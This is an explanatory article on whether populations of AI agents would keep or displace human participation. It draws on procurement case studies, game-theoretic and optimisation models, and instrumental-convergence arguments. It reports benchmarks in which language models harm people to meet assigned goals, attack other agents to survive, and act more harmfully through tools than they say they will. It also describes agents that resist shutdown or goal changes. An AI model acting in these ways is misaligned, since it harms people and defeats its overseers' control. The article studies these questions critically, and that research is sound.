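# Whether Populations of Interacting AI Agents Would Keep or Displace Human Participation

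## What it means for AI agents to keep or displace people

An AI agent is a program, today usually running on a large language model, that pursues a goal by taking actions such as placing an order, making an offer, or writing and running code. Companies increasingly let these agents deal with one another as well as with people, and economists, evolutionary theorists and AI safety researchers have begun to study how this affects human participation. Human participation means people doing work, making decisions or holding resources in ways that change a system's results. Displacement means that this participation falls towards zero, whether or not any agent, company or person intends it.

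Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers, too many for its buyers to bargain with one by one. *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues) reports that about a fifth of them had signed standard terms, often with no negotiation, because hiring more buyers would have cost more than they brought in. Walmart gave the job to a chatbot, which bargained with the suppliers' human staff. Few buyers can have lost work to it, since so little bargaining had gone on before. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) describes two systems that involve people less. One, at the shipping company Maersk, negotiates prices, and a human expert approves the final agreement. The other, at Walmart, settles replenishment terms for cheap, frequently bought goods without human approval.

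Suppliers can use agents too, in which case neither side needs a person to bargain. A human buyer may still approve contracts, or the agents may bypass the buyer. According to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), agents already close deals at scale, and companies are still working out how much authority to give them. Revilla and Saenz expect automation to free buyers for harder negotiations. But MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation* reports that buyers often reject such tools because they fear being marginalised or replaced.

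### Working, deciding, holding, and being provided for

A buyer can have a place in such a network in four ways, which arguments about AI and people often conflate. The buyer can do the work of finding suppliers, comparing bids and haggling. The buyer can make decisions by setting the aims, choosing the supplier or refusing the deal. The buyer can hold resources, such as shares in the firm or money to spend. Finally, the network can provide the buyer with a home and meals, whatever the buyer does. Being provided for does not count as participation, because nothing the buyer does changes the result.

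At Maersk, the agent has taken over much of the work, but a person still makes the decision, at least as long as that person sometimes rejects the agent's proposals. An approver who signs everything the agent proposes no longer affects the outcome, even if they are still formally the decision-maker.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) separated these senses further. The AI company gave each of 69 employees a $100 budget and an agent that ran on its model Claude. Employees said what they wanted to sell and buy in interviews of under ten minutes. The agents then bargained among themselves in an office marketplace and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, for goods that included a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls. Nobody could step in or veto a deal. The employees still owned the goods and the money, and they carried the goods to the exchange themselves, but they made no decisions during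 the bargaining.

Sellers who had asked for aggressive haggling got roughly $6 more per item sold, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had named in the interview. The instruction to be aggressive had no statistically significant effect of its own, though the trial may have been too small to detect one.

In an extended version of the purchasing case, agents conduct all the negotiations, other agents approve the contracts, and the firm's shares end up in a fund that agents also manage. The fund gives the former buyers housing, food and medical care for life, and they may live better than they did when they worked. Yet if they all changed their minds about what the firm should buy, whom it should buy from, or how much harm to a river is acceptable, the firm would still place the same orders. They have no work in the system, make none of its decisions and hold none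 of its resources.

Giving people cash instead of housing and meals would leave them more influence, because their spending affects what gets produced. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) notes that consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output today, and that labour has received around 60% of that output for over a century. The paper describes a future in which labour's share falls towards zero while people live well on capital income, redistribution or a basic income. Meanwhile, AI systems control a growing share of resources and make a growing share of economic decisions. People's absolute wealth holds up, but the usual measures of prosperity would not show their loss of relative influence.

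People routinely delegate decisions to accountants, pilots and elected representatives, while keeping ways to change the instructions or dismiss the delegate. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic means of restoring it. A buyer who can switch off a purchasing agent can regain control more easily than one whose firm has closed its purchasing department and no longer has anyone who knows how to run one.

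### How researchers model a mixed population

Researchers can't rerun an economy to see whether people stay in it, so much of the evidence comes from models. An agent-based model is a computer simulation in which many individuals follow set rules and researchers observe the collective result. The economist Thomas Schelling developed a famous one in the 1970s. Households of two kinds live on a grid, and each moves away if too few of its neighbours are of its own kind. In the version in the Center for Mind and Culture's *Agent-Based Modeling*, households that want only 33% of their neighbours to be similar, and so would be content as a local minority, still end up in segregated districts. At 66% the separation is much starker, and at 100% nobody ever settles. This kind of model suits questions about outcomes that nobody chose, because it shows how individual decisions can produce them.

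The word "human" can be misleading in this literature. *Carbon and Silicon, Coexist or Compete?* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) surveys 97 works on how humans and AI interact in agent-based simulations, where "humans" refers to the researchers who use the software. A researcher who adjusts a simulated town from outside is not one of its inhabitants, so their presence is no evidence that people would continue to participate in such a town.

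A hybrid population, by contrast, contains people and AI agents who interact with one another. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) describe the usual way to model one. The researcher places agents with simple fixed rules among individuals who adapt, and calculates how the whole population's behaviour shifts. They concede that such models leave out most of the complexity of present-day agents. The advantage of these models is that a reader can check the mathematics.

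That mathematics comes from evolutionary game theory. Each encounter gives each party a payoff, a number that stands for whatever makes its type spread, such as offspring in biology or profit or success in a market. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) explains that "evolution" can also mean changes in beliefs and norms. In the purchasing case, it can mean that one firm sees a rival's agent strike better bargains and copies the arrangement. If humans "die out" in such a model, they have disappeared from the role it represents, but the people themselves may be fine.

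Replicator dynamics uses payoffs to predict how each type's share of a population changes. A type's share grows when its payoff is above the population average and shrinks when it is below. In the round-by-round version, a type's next share equals its current share multiplied by its payoff and divided by the average payoff.

Evolutionary stability is a test of whether the process can settle on a strategy. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once it is common, a small number of users of another strategy cannot invade. The biologist John Maynard Smith showed that this holds exactly when one of two conditions is met. Either the common strategy earns more against itself than the newcomer earns against it, or those two payoffs are equal and the common strategy earns more against the newcomer than the newcomer earns against itself.

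Sometimes neither pure type is stable. In the Hawk–Dove game, two animals contest a resource of value V. Hawks fight each other, and the loser suffers harm C, which is greater than V. Doves retreat from Hawks and share with each other. Hawks do well among Doves and badly among Hawks, so the population settles at a mix in which a fraction V/C of the behaviour is Hawk.

### A worked example with two types

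The same arithmetic can lead a population to keep people or remove them. The numbers below are made up for illustration and represent the profit that a human or an AI negotiator makes on a deal.

| | Deals with a human | Deals with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| A human earns | 3 | 4 |
| An agent earns | 5 | 2 |

Agents here earn 5 when they meet a person but only 2 when they meet each other, perhaps because two agents haggle too long. If h is the human share of the population and everyone meets at random, the average human earns 3h + 4(1 − h) = 4 − h, and the average agent earns 5h + 2(1 − h) = 2 + 3h. Both earn 3.5 when h is one half.

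The mix returns to that point if something disturbs it. If humans start at 80% of the population, they earn 3.2 and agents earn 4.4, so the human share falls to about 74% after one round and 69% after two. If humans start at 20%, they earn 3.8 and agents earn 2.6, so the human share rises to 27% and then 33%. Neither type is evolutionarily stable alone, because a lone agent among humans earns 5 while they earn 3, and a lone human among agents earns 4 while they earn 2.

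If the payoff between two agents rises from 2 to 6 and nothing else changes, the average agent earns 5h + 6(1 − h), or 6 − h, which is 2 more than the average human at every mix. From an even split, the human share falls to 39% after one round, 10% after five and under 2% after ten. It never recovers because agents are now evolutionarily stable, since an agent earns 6 against other agents and a human earns only 4.

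The agents in the example displace people without having any goal concerning them or treating them any worse than before. A human still earns 3 from another human and 4 from an agent, so the average human payoff rises from 3.5 towards 4 as humans become rarer and meet more agents. Humans vanish because agents gain more from one another, and the process depends only on how the two groups' payoffs compare.

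If two agents each earn *a* from interacting with each other, with *a* below 4, the human share settles at (4 − *a*)/(6 − *a*). This share is a half when *a* is 2, a third when *a* is 3, and a fifth when *a* is 3.5, and it reaches zero at the tipping point, where *a* is 4. Humans stay as long as a rare human among agents earns more than the agents do, so the payoff between agents can rise for some time while people remain, until a further small increase removes them.

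Better models increase what real agents gain from one another, the quantity that changed in the illustration. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between language models acting as a buyer and a seller in a supply chain. The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of cases and the strongest never did, while efficiency rose from 91.0% to 98.9%. The agents still took almost three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in bargaining theory. No people bargained in the experiment, so it doesn't measure the human side of the comparison.

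Displacement can raise or lower the population's average payoff. When two agents earn 6 from each other, the average rises from 4.5 at an even split to 6 as humans disappear. But if we return to the original table and reduce what a human earns from an agent from 4 to 1, agents still earn more than humans at every mix and take over, and the average ends at 2, compared with 3 in an all-human population. Other payoffs produce a third kind of outcome, in which each type does best among its own kind and whichever starts out common enough takes over.

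All of this assumes that payoffs alone decide how fast each type grows. Tarnita and Traulsen (2025), in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or “When not to think cooperation”*, show that the replicator equation no longer gives the right forecast if two types also differ in how fast they multiply without interacting and the population size is capped. A type that loses the game can survive by growing faster, and a stable mix can collapse. Their argument concerns living things, but it also matters for software. Kulveit and colleagues note that a firm can replicate an AI system for the price of computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Because of this difference in growth rates, an even split that looks stable on payoffs alone might not last.

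### Three questions to put to every model

In many hybrid models, human participation cannot vary. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026) models people and AI agents who divide a sum of money. It fixes the number of humans at 100 on each side of the bargain, sets the number of agents, and lets only the humans' behaviour change. The model can show whether people become fairer, but not whether they leave, because it assumes they stay. To isolate how the models bargain, Liang and Xu left out the human sign-off that surrounds real purchasing systems, so the absence of people from their negotiations is not evidence about whether firms could do without them.

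The process may optimise one firm's profit, the efficiency of a whole network or the survival of a shared resource, and human participation may count towards that goal as a benefit, as a cost or not at all. In the worked example it does not count, and the average payoff is highest once the last human has gone, so an observer who tracked only the average payoff would report a success.

In the first version of the example, the agents needed people, since a population of agents alone earned 2 apiece and had a clear payoff incentive to deal with humans. Agents could also need people as customers, for legal permission or for repair after a breakdown. Repair is central to *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026). Kulveit and colleagues also rest much of their case on need, arguing that economies and states have served people tolerably because they could not run without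 them. But need alone does not settle which kind of place people get. Lo and Zhao begin from the novelist Samuel Butler, who supposed in 1863 that machines would treat people kindly because they would depend on people as people depend on the lower animals. Farmers feed and shelter the cattle they depend on, but give them no say in running the farm.

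## What the agents optimise, and when that leaves people out

Suppose an agent runs a purchasing network and has to get as much work done as it can with a fixed supply of energy. That aim neither favours nor excludes people, so whether they keep any of the work depends on other facts about the network. A small made-up optimisation problem can show which ones.

### Human and agent work under a resource cap

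Let *h* be the amount of human work and *a* the amount of agent work. Both use energy, and the planner chooses *h* and *a* to maximise output while keeping total energy use within the cap.

If the two kinds of work are perfect substitutes, output is the human contribution plus the agents' contribution. The planner does best to spend each unit of energy on whichever side produces more with it, so that side gets all the energy even if it is only 1% more productive.

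Now suppose that output is h^0.1 × a^0.9, so nothing gets done if either kind of work is missing. A 1% increase in human work raises output by about 0.1%, and a 1% increase in agent work raises it by about 0.9%. Shifting a little energy from one side to the other stops raising output when agents get nine times as much as people, so the best split gives people a tenth of the energy. If the agents become a thousand times more productive, output rises about 500-fold at every possible split, so the best split stays the same.

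*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) calls the rule behind this the resource balance principle. A rational system shifts resources towards whichever part gains more from an extra unit, until an extra unit adds the same everywhere. When human and AI work are perfect substitutes, an extra unit of the weaker one always adds less, so it ends up with no resources. In the second case, an extra hour of human work adds more as that work becomes scarcer, so the planner never cuts it to zero.

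The tenth comes from the exponent, which assumes that human work stays essential. The elasticity of substitution measures how readily one input replaces another. It is infinite for perfect substitutes and 1 for the formula above. If both kinds of work carry equal weight and agents are 100 times as productive per unit of energy, people get about 1% of the energy when the elasticity is 2 and about 91% when it is 0.5. Their share is larger in the second case because agent work is so plentiful that the shortage of human work limits output.

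The way the planner counts costs can matter as much. Here are three entries for a case in which people and agents do the same job and are perfect substitutes:

| | Output | Energy used | Output per unit of energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent | 10 | 50 | 0.2 |
| A person, at full cost | 1 | 100 | 0.01 |
| A person, at the extra cost of taking part | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |

With 1,000 units of energy, the planner can run 20 agents and produce 200. Taking on one person at their full energy requirement would mean giving up two agents, a loss of 20 for a gain of 1, so the planner takes on nobody. If a person needs only 4 units, the planner starts with people. Fifty people use 200 units and produce 50, and the remaining 800 units run 16 agents that produce 160, for a total of 210.

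Both figures can describe the same person. The 100 units include the food, housing and transport that people use whether or not they work, while the 4 units cover only what working adds, such as a desk and a screen. Counting only the 4 makes sense if somebody has already decided to feed and house these people. For fifty people, that decision takes another 4,800 units. An optimiser with authority over all 5,800 units could run 116 agents and produce 1,160. People rank first at the lower figure only because a decision made outside the optimisation protects their upkeep.

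Even then, people can be left out if the agents become more productive. When an agent produces 0.2 units of output per unit of energy, the planner takes on anyone who needs fewer than 5 extra units of energy. If the agents' output per unit of energy doubles, that limit falls to 2.5, and the planner takes on none of the fifty people.

Optimising for sustainability instead of efficiency changes little. If the aim is to produce an output of 200 with as little energy as possible, the planner compares the same figures and reaches the same ranking. With the lower figure for human energy use, fifty people and 15 agents need 950 units of energy, against 1,000 for agents alone. With the full figure, including people would increase energy use, so an environmental target would exclude them just as a profit target would.

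The planner's aim could also include people explicitly, by adding a bonus for each person who takes part on top of what they produce. If a person produces 1 and all the energy they use would otherwise have produced 20, the bonus has to exceed 19. Once the agents' output doubles, it has to exceed 39, so a bonus that keeps people involved today may be too small after the next upgrade. A rule that at least fifty people must work holds at any level of productivity, although the planner may lose the least output by giving them work that changes nothing. And if the bonus rewards only keeping people alive and comfortable, the planner can get it by providing for them without involving them in the work.

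### How useful means turn people into rivals

The planner in the illustration leaves people out without treating them as opponents. A stronger, well-known claim is that capable agents would compete with people, whatever the agents' goals. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that almost all advanced systems would protect themselves and their goals, and would acquire resources. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) developed this idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same intermediate goals.

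The argument begins with an agent that has a final goal, something it pursues for its own sake, and that chooses whatever best serves that goal. The goal has to extend some way into the future, but it can be as trivial as counting the grains of sand on a beach.

The next premise is that four means help with almost any such goal. The agent has a reason to preserve itself, because it can do more for the goal if it still exists later. It also has to keep the goal, since with a different one it would work towards something else. Better reasoning helps it choose well, and more resources let it do more.

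A further premise is that people can switch the agent off or rewrite its goal, and that they own or occupy things it could use. Bostrom writes in a footnote that people might be threats to such an agent and that "they certainly constitute physical resources."

Finally, the argument assumes that harm to people doesn't count against a plan. Omohundro illustrates this with a robot whose only goal is to win chess games against good players. It can't win if it is unplugged, so it has a reason to stop anyone who keeps trying to unplug it, and nothing in its goal weighs against killing them. Yet in Omohundro's example the robot also raises money to hire chess tutors, so it would employ people as long as they could teach it something.

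Bostrom qualifies most of these steps. Software that can copy itself may have little reason to preserve any one copy. An agent may change its goals to make its promises credible. It may not need more intelligence if it has reliable expert advice, which people might supply. The case for unlimited acquisition is strongest for a single superintelligence with no serious rival. Agents that face others of similar power may find that expansion is not worth the resources. Bostrom concedes that the strategic considerations are not fully understood, which leaves a large gap when the argument is applied to a population of agents.

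In *Self-Adversarial Surveillance for Superalignment*, Ishizaki and Sugiyama add the condition that the AI no longer needs human help in any area. They describe a line of language models in which each generation designs the next, and they give each model a list of scores on cognitive tasks. They expect a model to monitor people or compete with them if it pursues only the four instrumental goals and none of its scores is below the human level.

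The scores and the gloss describe different things. In the illustration, an agent produces ten times as much as a person, yet the planner takes on people first when their extra cost is 4 units. Someone who is worse at a task can still be useful, a point the discussion of wages and comparative advantage returns to. An agent with superhuman scores on every cognitive task may still need somebody to replace a broken power supply. The paper assumes that scores never fall from one generation to the next, but the condition may still never hold, because a score can stop rising below the human level.

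In an earlier paper, *Large Language Models*, Ishizaki and Sugiyama define intelligence as the power to achieve goals divided by the resources consumed. By that measure, a system that improves its own intelligence also raises its output per unit of resource, which raises the standard people have to meet to stay useful.

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) gives a mathematical version of the argument. In its model, the universe is divided into separate regions, and an agent's total score is the sum of its scores for each region's final state. Resources gained in one region can be used in others. Suppose people live in a region whose state does not affect the agent's score. If the agent can extract more resources from that region than it uses in extracting them, and those resources would raise its score elsewhere above the best it could reach without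 drawing on the region, then every optimal plan extracts something from the region.

The result can still hold if the agent cares a little about the people's region. Let Δu be the difference between the agent's scores for the best and worst states of that region. The result holds whenever the extra resources would raise the score elsewhere above *u* + Δu. The bonus in the illustration has the same problem, because a fixed weight on people protects them only until the alternative becomes valuable enough to outweigh it.

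The theorem is weaker than it may sound, because "extracting" covers any action that brings in new resources, including buying them from the inhabitants. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that an agent trades with people as long as trade yields more than taking what they have. Concluding that the agent would exclude people requires the further assumption that it is powerful enough to take things using few resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model also assumes a perfect maximiser, which they describe as more or less omniscient, and accounts for other agents only by supposing that the maximiser can predict them.

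### Needing people and valuing them

An agent has an instrumental reason to keep people when their work helps it achieve something else, and a final reason when its goal includes them. The person who uses 4 units of energy and produces 1 is kept for an instrumental reason. The bonus for each participant gives the planner a final reason to keep people.

An agent's instrumental reasons for involving people can disappear when circumstances change. A chess robot, for example, has no reason to go on paying tutors once it outplays them. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. It may promote human welfare if that is the best way to get more digits, but it will stop as soon as it expects to get more by destroying humanity. Years of good conduct would be no evidence against this, since the agent would have had the same goal all along.

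However, an agent's need for people gives them leverage while it lasts. Tutors with something to teach the robot can refuse or ask for more money. People an agent keeps because it values them have nothing comparable to withhold, so their position depends on exactly what it values.

A toy model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares shows how that can go wrong. Each region is a row of bits, each 0 or 1. The agent can burn a bit, which permanently destroys it and yields a unit of energy, or spend a unit of energy to flip one. Its score is the number of 1s, weighted by region. If the people's region has zero weight and there is enough to improve elsewhere, the agent burns all of that region's bits or all but one. If the region has a positive weight, the agent burns bits or sets them to 1 until at most one 0 remains. Inhabitants who preferred some particular pattern of 0s and 1s would lose it in either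 case. Even a large weight on their region gives them no say in what happens there.

An agent that values human participation for its own sake has a reason to preserve that goal, a tendency called goal integrity, and so to resist any change that would remove it. But the agent has the same reason to resist people who want to revise the goal, and doing so would take an important decision away from them.

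Omohundro recommends building agents with cooperative goals and creating laws and enforcement for them. Laws can give an agent an instrumental reason to respect people even if its own goal doesn't, as long as someone can still enforce them.

### Llama 3 with and without a goal about humanity

Ishizaki and Sugiyama tried giving an explicit goal about people to Llama 3, a language model that Meta released in 2024 and that newer models have long since surpassed. They instructed it to design tools for itself that would serve self-preservation, goal integrity, intelligence enhancement and resource acquisition. They fed its output back in as part of its next input so that it could build on its own plans. They ran this 100 times with those four goals and 100 times with "preservation of humanity" added at the top of the list.

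Llama 3 then rated the resulting texts for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness and gave each an overall score, on a scale from −100 to 100. Two people rated the same texts, using the model's ratings as a reference.

| Mean overall score | Four goals | With "preservation of humanity" first |
|---|---|---|
| Rated by Llama 3 | 89.17 | 91.16 |
| Rated by two people | 94.57 | 94.82 |

Ishizaki and Sugiyama report that human and model raters both found a significant improvement on every item, but their figures don't support this. The human raters' average for helpfulness fell slightly, from 92.83 to 92.48. Their overall scores differ by 0.25 points, with standard deviations of more than 1, which could easily be chance with two sets of 100 texts. The gap of about two points in the model's scores is too large to explain that way, but the same model wrote the texts. The human ratings are not an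 independent check either, because the raters could see the model's scores.

The high scores in the first column are some evidence against the rivalry argument. The experiment gave Llama 3 the four goals that supposedly turn people into competitors, and the model proposed backups, firewalls and strategic partnerships. Its training to produce acceptable text may explain these answers, and so may the task. Omohundro and Bostrom predict that agents will adopt the four goals as means to something else, but the experiment assigned them as ends in themselves, so a model listing ways to preserve itself had no further goal for people to obstruct.

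Ratings of such texts can't show whether an agent would exclude people or cooperate with them. Llama 3 only wrote descriptions of tools, because the researchers had switched off the part of their system that runs code. There was no scarce resource to share and nobody to exclude. One of the texts proposes algorithms that minimise waste and maximise output. A firm could use such an algorithm to help its buyers or to replace them, and a rater can't tell which from the description. Ratings for honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness also don't measure whether people would still do any of the work or make any of the decisions.

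Adding the fifth goal did change the vocabulary. The word "human" appeared 852 times in the texts produced with that goal. It wasn't among the twenty most common words in the other texts, where the twentieth appeared 244 times. But the instruction itself had introduced the word. It also explained "preservation of humanity" as being favourable and harmless to humans, which an agent could achieve by looking after people who don't participate in anything.

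An earlier experiment by Ishizaki and Sugiyama bears more directly on their condition. In it, Llama 3 designed a module for hardware repair and sought human cooperation because it was poorly equipped to do the repairs itself. It also designed modules to monitor dangers. This fits the idea that agents turn to people for work they can't do themselves, though Llama 3 only produced a plan that mentioned human technicians. The experiment also suggests that an agent may enlist people and monitor threats at the same time.

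### Changing the objective and measuring the harm

Newer experiments present models with trade-offs. *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) studied conflicts between an agent's survival and avoiding harm to humans, using 11 models and 570 simulation runs. Every agent was given the same primary goal, which was to survive by maintaining its power for 13 rounds. The design allows comparisons between models and between levels of scarcity, but it can't show what agents would have done with a different goal.

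Small changes in how a prompt frames a situation can greatly change how agents behave. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), two agents ran short of energy and could attack each other for it. OpenAI's GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials under the default prompt and in 16.7% when the prompt presented the situation as a game. Four other models never attacked under either prompt. The attack rates are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests very few trials. The potential victims were also other agents rather than people.

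*ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to varying a model's objective while measuring how it treats people. A language model acts as a manager with a target, such as a higher crop yield, and chooses between an option that meets the target but harms some people and one that avoids the harm but performs worse. In a control set, the harm falls on cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture. The researchers then repeated the test with an added instruction that nothing mattered except achieving the goal.

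| Model | Spared people | Spared people when told that only the goal matters | Met the target at the expense of objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 1% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 9% | 97% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 87% | 76% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 90% | 13% |

The added instruction removes people from the objective in plain language. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro almost entirely stopped protecting people, although when asked directly it rated the harmful options much as people did. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 kept most of their restraint. The column for objects shows that Claude Sonnet 4 also usually refused to sacrifice furniture, so some of what looks like concern for people may be reluctance to choose any option that damages something.

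All the models became more reluctant to choose harm when it affected 15% of people instead of 5%. Several, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose harm more often when the benefit rose from 10% to 50%. The benchmark's eight kinds of harm include job displacement, injury and eviction, but the overall scores don't show how the models treated job displacement. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

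Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, varied the goal more systematically. They paired 14 goals with 18 harms, which gave 252 conflicts in which a model could save its goal only by doing the harm. They tested one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. First they had it compare goals with goals and harms with harms, and from its answers they built a scale of importance and a scale of severity. They then tried to predict how strongly it would lean towards the harmful choice with a simple formula:

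lean towards harm ≈ constant + (weight × importance of the goal) − (weight × severity of the harm)

The formula explained 56% of the variation in conflicts the researchers had held back, compared with 23% for the goals alone and 30% for the harms alone. To that extent, the model traded goals against harms, much like the planner with a fixed bonus for each person. A more important goal pushed the model towards harm by about the same amount whatever the harm was.

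The experiment also gives a reason to distrust a model's description of what it will do. The model chose harm in 47.8% of responses when it described its next action in a sentence, and in 73.8% when it had to act in the same scenarios by calling a software tool.

In a more realistic version, the model worked through a simulated mailbox. It took the harmful action in 45.3% of runs when the prompt spelled out the conflict and in 25.4% when it had to work out which action would save its goal. When it also had to find the relevant messages, the rate fell to 2.8%, but in 84% of those runs the model never settled the conflict either way. Among the runs that did settle it, about one in six ended in harm. A weak agent's low rate of harm may therefore come partly from failing to settle the conflict, a failure that a more capable agent would not share.

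ManagerBench and the mailbox experiment both put the model's goal in conflict with people's interests. The model can spare people by sacrificing some of its goal, but nobody in the scenarios can help it succeed. The experiments therefore measure how much weight a model gives people when it doesn't need their help. Separating that weight from the model's dependence on people requires experiments that vary both.

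## Simulated societies that contain only AI agents

Several researchers have built simulated societies made up entirely of AI agents. The agents share food, fish or energy, and the researchers record whether they cooperate, use up the resource or remove one another. No person takes part, so human participation can't rise or fall. The simulations show how agents treat one another when resources are scarce, and some of the researchers also draw conclusions about people.

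### Agreement among simulated agents

Astobiza (2025), in *Do AI agents trump human agency?*, built an agent-based model in NetLogo, a widely used program for such simulations. The model has four types of agent: cooperators hold the group together, defectors pursue their own gain, super-reciprocators amplify cooperation, and free riders exploit the efforts of others. Astobiza varied population density, the supply of resources and environmental stress, and tracked twelve metrics. Further experiments changed which agents were connected and how readily they adapted.

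Cooperation appeared and lasted only when the resource level was 6 or higher. At population densities below 0.4 the agents formed a strong consensus, and above 0.8 they fragmented and competed. Agents followed varied strategies under low stress. Their agreement broke down under moderate stress and returned under high stress, when they gave up their individual strategies. These thresholds are in the model's own units, so they don't correspond to a number of agents in a market or an amount of a real resource.

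The paper's abstract reports 157,097 iterations, meaning steps or repetitions of the simulation, while Astobiza's blog post about the project, *When artificial agents begin to outperform us*, describes a population of 157,000 agents. The figures are too close for coincidence, and the abstract's is more exact, so the number probably refers to iterations and does not indicate the size of the simulated society.

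Astobiza's argument rests mainly on a metric called alignment, which measures how closely the agents' behaviour converges on common goals. In AI safety, the word usually means that an AI system does what people intend, but a population that unanimously ignored human instructions would score high on this metric. In every scenario, alignment settled between 0.28 and 0.37.

That narrow range is hard to reconcile with the other results. If alignment varied by only 0.09 across all conditions, then by this measure the sparse populations that reached strong consensus can't have been much more aligned than the dense ones that fragmented. Another of the twelve metrics may capture the difference. The blog post also describes the agents as stable but uniform, but if the index runs from 0 to 1, as such indices usually do, a value that never exceeds 0.37 suggests that they still disagree a good deal.

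### From agreeing agents to redundant people

Astobiza's argument in the blog post is roughly that agents that adapt and optimise come to agree with one another, which makes their society stable but less diverse. On this account, human judgement is a source of diversity in decisions, so AI systems leave less room for it as they become more coherent. The process could end in what the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra calls the "obsolescence regime", where human input is no longer technically necessary. Astobiza doesn't want to stop the development of autonomous agents, but recommends setting boundaries that preserve human oversight and building AI systems that incorporate a variety of values.

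The simulation is relevant only to the claims about agents, because nothing in it represents a human being. Its four types of agent aren't specific to AI, since economists and biologists have long used cooperators, defectors and free riders to model people and animals. The program would have produced the same numbers if Astobiza had called the agents villagers, so the numbers don't support the conclusion that AI makes human judgement redundant. Astobiza also warns in the abstract against mistaking the patterns for intelligence, because the agents only follow rules.

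Agreement among agents can also rise or fall without any change in human participation. Suppose every purchasing agent in a market asks a person to approve any contract above $10,000. The agents agree perfectly, yet people still make all the large decisions. If the agents instead follow a hundred different strategies, none of which involves asking a person, they agree very little, and people make none of the decisions.

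Astobiza's main real-world example, AI-assisted hiring, relies on a study by Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025). *No Thoughts Just AI* describes an experiment in which 528 people screened applicants for 16 occupations. In each scenario, a participant had four minutes to read a job description and five resumes and choose three people to interview. Participants did this without recommendations, with simulated AI recommendations that favoured no racial group, and with simulated AI recommendations that favoured one.

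Without recommendations, or with neutral ones, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured a group, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. They did so whether the bias matched common stereotypes or contradicted them, which suggests that the recommendations influenced their choices more than any prejudice they already had. The participants formally made every decision, but they acted much like an approver who signs whatever an agent proposes.

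This is evidence that people can keep a role but lose much of their effect on the result. It may overstate the loss, because the researchers deliberately chose work histories of similar quality, so participants lost nothing by following the recommendation. A recruiter who could see that the software had picked a worse candidate might resist more. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand also raised the selection of candidates who didn't fit the stereotype by 13%, so the deference can change.

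However, the experiment and the simulation involve different mechanisms. Wilson and colleagues' participants deferred to a recommendation, and the researchers never varied the level of agreement among AI systems. Astobiza calls the simulation a "structural analogue" of hiring, and the link is only an analogy. A direct test would add human members whose choices can change the outcome, and count how often they still change it as the agents' agreement rises.

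### Five agents and a lake

Language-model agents can argue, promise and change their minds, so they make richer subjects than agents with four fixed types. Researchers often study them in a commons, a shared resource that regrows but collapses if its users take too much. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced one such simulation, called GovSim.

In its fishing version, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. At the start of each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch. All the catches happen at once, and everyone then learns what the others took. The agents then talk in ordinary language and may agree on a limit. At the end of the month, the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers. A run lasts 12 months. Two other versions apply the same arithmetic to a pasture and a polluted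 river.

Five agents share a lake that holds 100 tons of fish when full. If each takes 10 tons a month, the remaining 50 tons double to 100, and they can continue indefinitely. If each takes 12 tons, the remaining 40 tons grow back to only 80. A second month at that rate leaves 20 tons, which grow to 40. In the third month, the agents catch all 40 tons, which is less than the 60 they would need to take 12 each. Exceeding the sustainable catch by a fifth therefore empties the lake in three months, and each agent ends up with 32 tons instead of the 120 it could have caught in a year.

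The agents of 2024 mostly did worse than that. Piatti and colleagues gave each model 15 runs across the three versions. OpenAI's GPT-4o did best, keeping the resource going for the full 12 months in 8 runs, followed by Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus with 7 and GPT-4 Turbo with 6. Most of the other models used up the resource in the first month or two. These models are long out of date, but the follow-up experiments give some idea of why agents failed.

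Poor foresight seems to have caused much of the trouble. The researchers separately tested whether each model could choose a sustainable catch on its own. No model did so more than 30% of the time, and differences on this test accounted for 92% of the variation in how long the models' societies survived. Agents overused the resource by 22% more when they couldn't communicate. Survival rose by four months on average when the researchers put a sentence in each agent's memory about what would happen if everyone took too much. They based the sentence on universalisation, the moral test of asking "What if everybody did that?" But it also stated the largest sustainable catch, so it may have helped by giving agents a number they would otherwise have had to work out.

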